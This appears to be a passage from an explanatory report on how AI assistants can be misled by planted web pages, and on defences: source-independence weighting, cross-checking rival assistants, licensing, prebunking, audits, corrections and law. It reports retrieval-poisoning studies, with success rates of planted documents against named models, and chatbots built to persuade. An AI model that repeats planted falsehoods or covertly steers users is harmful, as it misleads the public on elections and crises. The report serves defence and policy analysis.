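Related reports aren't always copies. Three reporters who interview the same witness share the witness's mistakes, but each may catch something the others missed. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated that, in a simple artificial world, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if they are exact copies. When instructed to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and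 GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases with unrelated errors, and their probability estimates became less accurate. The instruction works better for ten reprints of a press release than for ten newspapers that each sent a reporter to the same ministry briefing.

Two other approaches look more promising. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, software removed detected copies before the model saw them. This cut the share of copied lies that models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths by at most 4.2 points. The filter had no effect on reworded lies unless it also compared names and numbers, and nothing they tried worked against separate outlets that had agreed on the same lie. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to judge citations, independence and conflicts together, which raised its accuracy from 38 to 84 percent. They then used its scores to train a search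 assistant, and the share of its answers in the top three of seven grades for use of evidence rose from 19 to 40 percent.

### Asking a second assistant

Cross-checking helps most with mistakes that only one model or company makes. A user who had asked any rival assistant about South Africa in May 2025 would have seen that something was wrong with Grok. Planted pages are harder to catch this way, because several assistants may find them.

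*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports how five models responded to the same planted documents in 15 attack scenarios. The attack succeeded in seven scenarios (46.7 percent) against GPT-5.3, the most resistant model, and in 14 (93.3 percent) against Llama 4, the least resistant. The two must therefore have failed together in six or seven scenarios, while only one failed in seven to nine. Someone comparing their answers would have had a warning about half the time. The test was small and examined models one at a time, not people using two assistants, but it suggests that comparing assistants retains some of its benefit when both read the same planted pages.

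Consulting different assistants helps mainly because some are more cautious than others. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) found that several open models often repeated planted answers, while OpenAI's gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer. A majority vote would miss this warning because a refusal doesn't count for either side. Users do better to check the sources whenever assistants disagree or one declines to answer. In a data void, a cautious assistant may be the only one that doesn't repeat the falsehood, but it can't supply the truth either.

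Choosing assistants that use different search engines also helps. According to Siskind, Claude uses Brave and Gemini uses Google's own index, while ChatGPT has in the past used a mix of Bing and Google. A planted page that ranks highly on one search engine may not appear on another. But if an attacker plants several hundred pages, some will probably appear on both.

In practice, people seldom consult a second source of any kind. Few even click from a chatbot to the original source, and asking a second assistant takes more effort than clicking a link. Source diversity will therefore protect few users if it depends on them to compare sources. A company could check answers itself by running important questions through a second search index or a rival's model and telling users when the results differ. That would cost more per answer, so it makes most sense for subjects such as elections, deaths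 and medicines.

### More developers and more points of entry

A market with many developers limits how far one insider or owner can reach. It also gives attackers more companies to try, and small ones may have weaker security. A simple calculation shows how these effects compare. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious compromise in a given year, independently of the others. If one company serves everyone, there is a 2 percent chance that everyone is exposed. If ten companies serve equal shares, the chance that at least one is compromised is

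1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent. But the chance that three or more are compromised in the same year is only about 0.09 percent. The average share of users exposed is 2 percent in both cases.

The objection that more providers mean more incidents is correct, but most of the incidents would be small. Accepting more small incidents makes sense as a defence against an attack on a whole population, which must reach many people, but not for a parliament whose members all use one small supplier. If small companies were twice as easy to compromise, average exposure would double, although a very large attack would remain unlikely.

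The calculation no longer holds if the ten companies adapt the same open model or buy search results from the same index. A regulator who wants diversity would have to look at suppliers as well as brand names.

### Sources outside AI

A newspaper, an archive or a witness can contradict every assistant at once. But a source outside AI helps only if its information didn't come from an assistant. The Kenyan journalist's article doesn't help, because its turnout figure came from one. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of US news articles. Those articles may still be accurate and well checked, but readers can't assume that news articles are independent of AI.

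The most useful outside sources have their own access to events, such as a reporter in the region, a court's records or a statistical office's original tables. Some professions already count evidence by its origin. According to Krishna and colleagues, the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all reports of one study and treat the study as the unit of interest. Metales and colleagues note that newsrooms applying the two-source rule likewise count independent sources, not publications.

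### Whether assistants can read good journalism

None of these methods works if the accurate pages never reach the assistant. Siskind cites a figure from the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71 percent of major news sites block AI retrieval. Publishers have good reasons to block it, since AI companies mostly don't pay them and readers who get a complete answer may never visit the site. State media have less reason to, because they usually want to be read and don't depend on subscriptions.

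Suppose an assistant can draw on 100 pages about a conflict, 80 from independent news sites and 20 from state media. If 71 percent of the independent pages are blocked, about 23 remain, and state media's share rises from 20 to about 46 percent. Blocking also weakens defences like RobustRAG, which need genuine pages to outnumber planted ones.

Licensing is the obvious remedy. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that assistants answer questions about current events from a set of trusted and "ideally compensated" news outlets. If licences reopened half of the blocked pages in the example, state media's share would fall to about 28 percent. Payment would also support the reporting that fills data voids.

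But licences can create new shared dependencies. If every AI company signs with the same two news agencies, an error at one of them reaches every assistant. Exclusive deals would make assistants differ more from one another but leave each with fewer sources. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay newspapers in small languages, where state media's share of the web tends to be highest. And a licensed source isn't necessarily independent. Siskind, who classifies the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera as state-aligned, reports that it and Google were openly discussing an AI partnership in November 2025.

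Siskind recommends that AI companies rank state-controlled media lower and that the US government demand transparency about citations when it buys AI. Neither measure would increase the number of accurate pages available.

Public-interest access would be narrower than a general licence. Publishers could let assistants retrieve articles about elections, disasters and public health without letting companies train on them, and governments or foundations could pay for this in languages that the market neglects. Nobody has shown how much such access would improve answers. The nearest evidence is Full Fact's test, in which several models corrected false answers once a free fact check was online. Opening fact checks also costs much less than opening whole newspapers. Ferentinos and colleagues argue that developers who rely on fact-checking organisations should consider supporting them financially,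 and cite Africa Check as one whose local knowledge would be useful. Access can't supply reporting that doesn't exist, so somebody would still have to go to the border region to find out that no vote took place.

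## Epistemic resilience in users, institutions and law

Some false answers will get past every defence described so far. Epistemic resilience is the ability of people and institutions to keep forming accurate beliefs, and to recover them, when someone has corrupted some of their sources. The Kenyan newspaper that printed the invented turnout figure would need to notice that the source was corrupt, continue reporting without it, and recover by correcting the article and telling its readers. Most proposals help with only one or two of these three tasks.

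### Warning people in advance

Prebunking, also called inoculation, means warning people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek et al., 2025) used five experiments with 11,759 people to test how long the effect lasts. In one, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the human causes of global warming. Their estimates of how many experts agree fell by 4.8 percentage points, but rose by 7.3 points among people who had read a warning first.

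Researchers often report such results as an effect size:

*d* = (average with the warning − average without it) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. If *d* is 0.74, a randomly chosen person who had the warning does better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 70 percent of the time. If *d* is 0.28, that falls to 58 percent, and with no effect it would be 50 percent.

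| Type of prebunking | *d* immediately | *d* after 29 days | *d* after 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Online game about six techniques | 0.78 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Short video about emotional language | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text was tested on an easier task than the game and the video, because it prepared people for the specific claim they were about to read. The game and the video taught general techniques, which people then had to recognise in unfamiliar posts. The best reminder for the video repeated how to spot emotional language. A reminder that only stressed the danger of misinformation made little difference. With brief reminders, the effects of prebunking can last three months or more, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus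 statement from the American Psychological Association.

Whether prebunking changes what people do is less clear. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, showed a similar video as an advertisement on Twitter and found no meaningful change in what users posted. But only about 7.5 percent of the people they targeted may have seen it. If the video had cut those people's sharing of unreliable links by a tenth, the average across everyone targeted would have fallen by only 0.75 percent, which would be easy to miss.

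Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques such as emotional language, but a compromised assistant can state a false turnout figure in a neutral tone without using any of them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from static posts and headlines, so nobody knows how well the training works in a conversation that mixes helpful answers with manipulative ones.

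Warning people about the chatbot itself can work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who learned that a chatbot was meant to persuade them shifted their attitudes by 6.3 points, compared with about 13 for people who didn't. Learning only that they were talking to an AI made no difference. But whoever has compromised an assistant won't disclose its purpose, so users could get only a general warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade. A warning of this kind succeeded in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Steering is still difficult to notice. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 35 percent of people detected it when they had an explicit warning and could see "Sponsored" labels.

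### Whether warnings make people doubt the truth

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong one of three common measures: a fact check, tips for spotting false news, or news coverage about misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most versions lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to be significant. When the researchers followed up in the United States a week later, both effects had disappeared. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* likewise found that tips about health news made Americans more suspicious of accurate reports about cancer.

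Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025). They reanalysed 33 prebunking experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. The two results are compatible, since Hoes's team tested neither games nor training videos. But two of the researchers behind the reanalysis, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also helped run the experiments by Maertens's team, and an earlier reanalysis of prebunking games found that they increased scepticism without improving judgement.

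One possible remedy is to tell people that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They taught the main strategies, along with that reminder, to some of the 749 Americans in their experiment. Participants then rated true claims and AI-written false ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The training didn't lower belief in true claims. It widened the average gap between the two ratings by 0.23 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but on unfamiliar subjects the gain was 0.42 points and significant.

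The result for unfamiliar subjects matters most here because data voids are full of them. The gain is still small, and only 4.1 percent of the trained participants' explanations for their ratings of false claims mentioned a strategy they had learned. Hoes's team also tested broader tips for recognising balanced reporting as well as bias, but these were no better at protecting belief in true claims.

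### Longer teaching and the habit of checking

The most encouraging evidence comes from a much longer course. *Countering Misinformation Early*, by Amar and colleagues, reports a trial with 13,592 teenagers in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. Half the villages got four 90-minute classes on judging health information over several months. The others got English lessons, so that both groups put in similar effort. Students in the health information classes practised checking sources and acted out how to disagree with a parent who repeats a false rumour.

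*Countering Misinformation Early* reports that the students became significantly better at telling true information from false and relied less on unreliable sources. The improvement was still there four months later, extended to political claims, which the course hadn't focused on, and reached the students' parents. By contrast, Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* reports a trial with 1,224 participants in India during the 2019 election, which tested a single hour of training and found no significant average effect. The two trials differed in many other ways, including the participants' ages, so the extra hours may not fully explain the different results.

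Few students in Bihar used the internet, let alone an AI assistant. They learned to ask a health worker or find another source, which would help them get information if an assistant became unreliable. But they might not think to doubt the assistant.

Giving people another source doesn't ensure that they will check a chatbot's answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who could use both a chatbot and a web search engine. Some trusted the chatbot by default and rarely checked its answers, while others were sceptical whether or not it was accurate. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot. People who understood chatbots better more often found the right answer when the chatbot misled them.

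Using an assistant as a fact-checker may not build these skills either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that conversations with AI corrected people's false beliefs but did not make people better at judging claims later. Such conversations help people recover from misinformation if the assistant is reliable, but leave them poorly prepared for a compromised one.

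### Institutions that can continue without AI

Individuals can't check everything, so they depend on newsrooms, universities, courts and public agencies. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for Demos, examines how these institutions might cope in an emergency. In September 2025, Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts to work through four imaginary crises. The experts mapped how people, companies and officials would react in each, then looked for points where an intervention would help.

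*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a hypothetical run on British banks. Hostile states spend a long time spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about the banks. Small thefts from real accounts then look like proof of a cover-up. Customers rush to move their money, banking systems slow down, and one bank's request for government help seems to confirm the rumours. A similar but smaller incident happened in 2019, when false WhatsApp rumours led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent.

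A compromised assistant could make such a crisis worse, because frightened customers would ask it whether their money was safe. The falsehood would need to go uncorrected for only a few hours, whereas a slow campaign to change political opinion might need months. Correcting falsehoods quickly therefore matters much more in a crisis.

The experts identified seven areas for government action. Media literacy and records of where content came from would mainly help people notice falsehoods. Local newspapers and secure digital infrastructure would keep information flowing. Emergency procedures for online platforms and better government planning would speed up recovery, and managing the risks of AI could help with all three. Because these judgements are based on invented scenarios, they identify plausible weak points but can't establish how likely a crisis is or how well any measure would work.

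*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, focuses on the AI systems themselves. It argues that an assistant should prove its competence in a subject before people rely on it there, be honest about what it doesn't know, and make claims that others can test and refute. For example, the assistant should be able to list its sources, explain how it weighed conflicting ones and say what would change its conclusion. A user who asked about the border region's vote could then discover that every source was a new website. But the researchers acknowledge that people may ignore long explanations, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one.

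The paper's best-known idea for managing without a corrupted source is to create "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Groups of libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them as a reference for both people and AI systems. The paper gives the idea a single sentence and doesn't explain who would choose the contents or how often anyone would update them.

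A sanctuary, or protected archive of older information, would be most useful for recovery. If false claims spread through encyclopedias and training data, developers could compare the current versions with an older protected copy. Storing copies with several institutions in different countries would make it harder for one insider or government to change them all. A sanctuary would help much less with new events. If invented pages described a vote in a border region last week, an archive could show that no reliable source had mentioned the vote before those pages appeared, but it couldn't establish what happened there.

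Institutions need people who can investigate new events for themselves. The Google researchers recommend investing in journalists, librarians, editors and academics for this reason, and warn that people who leave too much thinking to AI may lose the skills to do it themselves. To keep those skills, the Kenyan newspaper would need a reporter with contacts near the region and an archive that staff can search without an assistant. Staff would also have to practise, perhaps by producing one edition a month without AI. This costs money every month but helps only when something goes wrong, so newspapers already short of money are unlikely to pay for it without help.

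### Early warning and corrections

People can't recover from a compromise until someone discovers it. Parts of an early-warning system exist, but nobody has joined them together.

| Measure | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Repeated audits by NewsGuard and many single studies | Frequent public tests of the same questions on all the main assistants |
| Shared incident reports | The AI Incident Database, the OECD's record, and reports of serious incidents under EU law | A routine way for companies to warn one another about planted falsehoods |
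| Corrections | Companies fix answers and sometimes make a public statement | Messages to the people who received the false answer |

Frequent audits can greatly reduce the number of people who see a false answer before it is discovered. In the earlier example, 120,000 people a week got the false version of the border region's vote. An auditor who asked about the vote once a month would find the problem after 15 days on average, when about 257,000 people had seen the false version. With hourly checks, that number would fall to about 360. Both figures assume that the border region was on the auditor's list.

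The two public databases rely mainly on news coverage, so they record incidents that somebody has already noticed. They are useful for studying patterns but too slow to give much warning. Companies could provide earlier warning by sharing what they find, such as the addresses of planted pages, as security firms already do with computer viruses.

Telling affected users would be new for AI companies, but there is a precedent in social media. In January 2018 Twitter emailed hundreds of thousands of Americans who had followed accounts run by a Russian propaganda organisation or shared their posts. An AI company could search its stored conversations for a false claim and send a correction to everyone who had received it. In the conspiracy experiments, specific corrections reversed the beliefs a model had induced, which suggests that this could work well.

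It would miss many people, though. If half of the 257,000 had been signed in and a third of those opened the message, it would reach about 43,000. Searching private conversations also raises privacy concerns, which would grow if the company kept the conversations longer so that it could send corrections. A public register of false answers would reach fewer people but wouldn't require anyone's chat history. The Google researchers propose something similar, a public log of important model updates and retracted outputs.

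### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is likely to. An owner who secretly slanted an assistant before a referendum might break this law, but changing people's beliefs wouldn't be enough. A company that didn't know its assistant was repeating a planted page probably wouldn't break it.

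Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks to assess. This includes efforts to distort the beliefs of large populations, which describes hacking the truth quite closely. But the Act defines a serious incident by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a company might not have to report a false turnout figure.

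The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once designated by the Commission, to assess risks to elections and public debate every year. These include risks from deliberate manipulation of their service. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. Google Search and Bing are designated, so the rules cover the AI summaries in their results. The rules cover a separate assistant only if the Commission designates it too. These duties suit retrieval poisoning better than the ban on manipulation does, because they apply even when the company is the victim.

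People who sue over an AI assistant's false answers face obstacles even under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold after December 9, 2026, and doesn't require them to prove negligence. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not mistaken beliefs. It also excludes information itself, so courts may have to decide whether a false answer is a software defect or just bad information.

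In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong advice about fares. But in May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Both cases had an identifiable victim. It is hard to see who could sue over the invented vote, which defames nobody and costs its readers no money.

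Britain's Online Safety Act covers assistants that search the web, but mainly requires them to deal with illegal content and protect children. Most false statements aren't illegal, although the Act covers some foreign interference. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) concludes that responsibility is scattered across several British bodies, none of which is in charge of the whole problem. The charity recommends that the government place a legal duty on large platforms, search engines and AI systems to assess systemic risks, as the EU already does for large platforms and search engines. It also proposes a statutory Information Resilience Unit to run stress tests and coordinate the response to incidents. CETaS has separately urged the government to develop a crisis strategy specifically for AI-enabled disinformation (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter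 disinformation*).

The US federal government has focused more on political bias than on tampering. A July 2025 executive order instructed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement of July 2026 extends this concern to assistants the public uses. Neither measure would do much about web pages planted to mislead AI assistants.

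### Who decides which sources are reliable

Blocklists, source rankings and knowledge sanctuaries all require someone to judge reliability. The Strategist describes how users who dislike Grok's answers accuse it of bias or foreign influence, so that an argument about facts becomes one about "who is allowed to define truth". Even an assistant meant to be neutral needs some standard for choosing sources if it searches the web, because it has to read some pages and ignore others.

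A central list of approved sources would be consistent and public, and small companies could use it without hiring their own experts. But a government or lobby group that captured the list could change the answers of every assistant that used it, without altering any of the models. Even a list compiled honestly would tend to exclude new or small publications, including the local ones most likely to have information about an obscure region.

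In 2018, the London School of Economics' Truth, Trust and Technology Commission responded to a related danger by proposing an independent agency to monitor online platforms. But it was "firmly and unanimously against" any regulator that had formal links to government or aimed to regulate truth, according to The Communication Initiative.

Leaving the choice of trusted sources to AI companies avoids a state list but gives the same power to a few executives. xAI changed how Grok treated a whole class of sources by instructing it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Other companies make such choices less openly, and a newspaper that disappears from an assistant's answers may never learn why. Competition limits this power only if users can tell that the answers have changed.

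The Google researchers suggest a "marketplace of epistemic models", in which people choose assistants with different standards of evidence. Independent testers would check that each assistant followed its stated standards. The marketplace would prevent any one group from controlling every answer, but people might choose the assistant that agreed with them. The researchers also want experts, educators and community representatives to help set the standards. That would make it harder for one group to take control of the standards, although the participants would still have to settle their disagreements.

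Full Fact proposes a narrower use of public authority that would require large online services to make high-quality information more prominent, but only during defined periods of high risk, such as elections, and under published criteria. A government could still abuse this power by declaring an emergency, but the public would know when the special rules applied.

Regulators can avoid many judgements about truth by regulating procedures. They could require companies to publish how they rank sources, record every change to the ranking, let publishers appeal and give outside researchers access for testing. Those rules would expose a sudden change in favour of one government without requiring an official to decide which newspaper was right. Such rules are probably the safest first legal step, though they wouldn't stop a company from openly adopting a bad standard.

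An assistant that ranks official sources first can fail in the cases that matter most, even though the standard looks sensible. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, government department websites were the only source that more British adults trusted than distrusted to provide accurate information. The standard would therefore suit many of them, and the assistant would usually be right about election results. For the border region, however, the official source would be the occupying government's electoral commission, so the assistant would put the invented turnout figure at the top.
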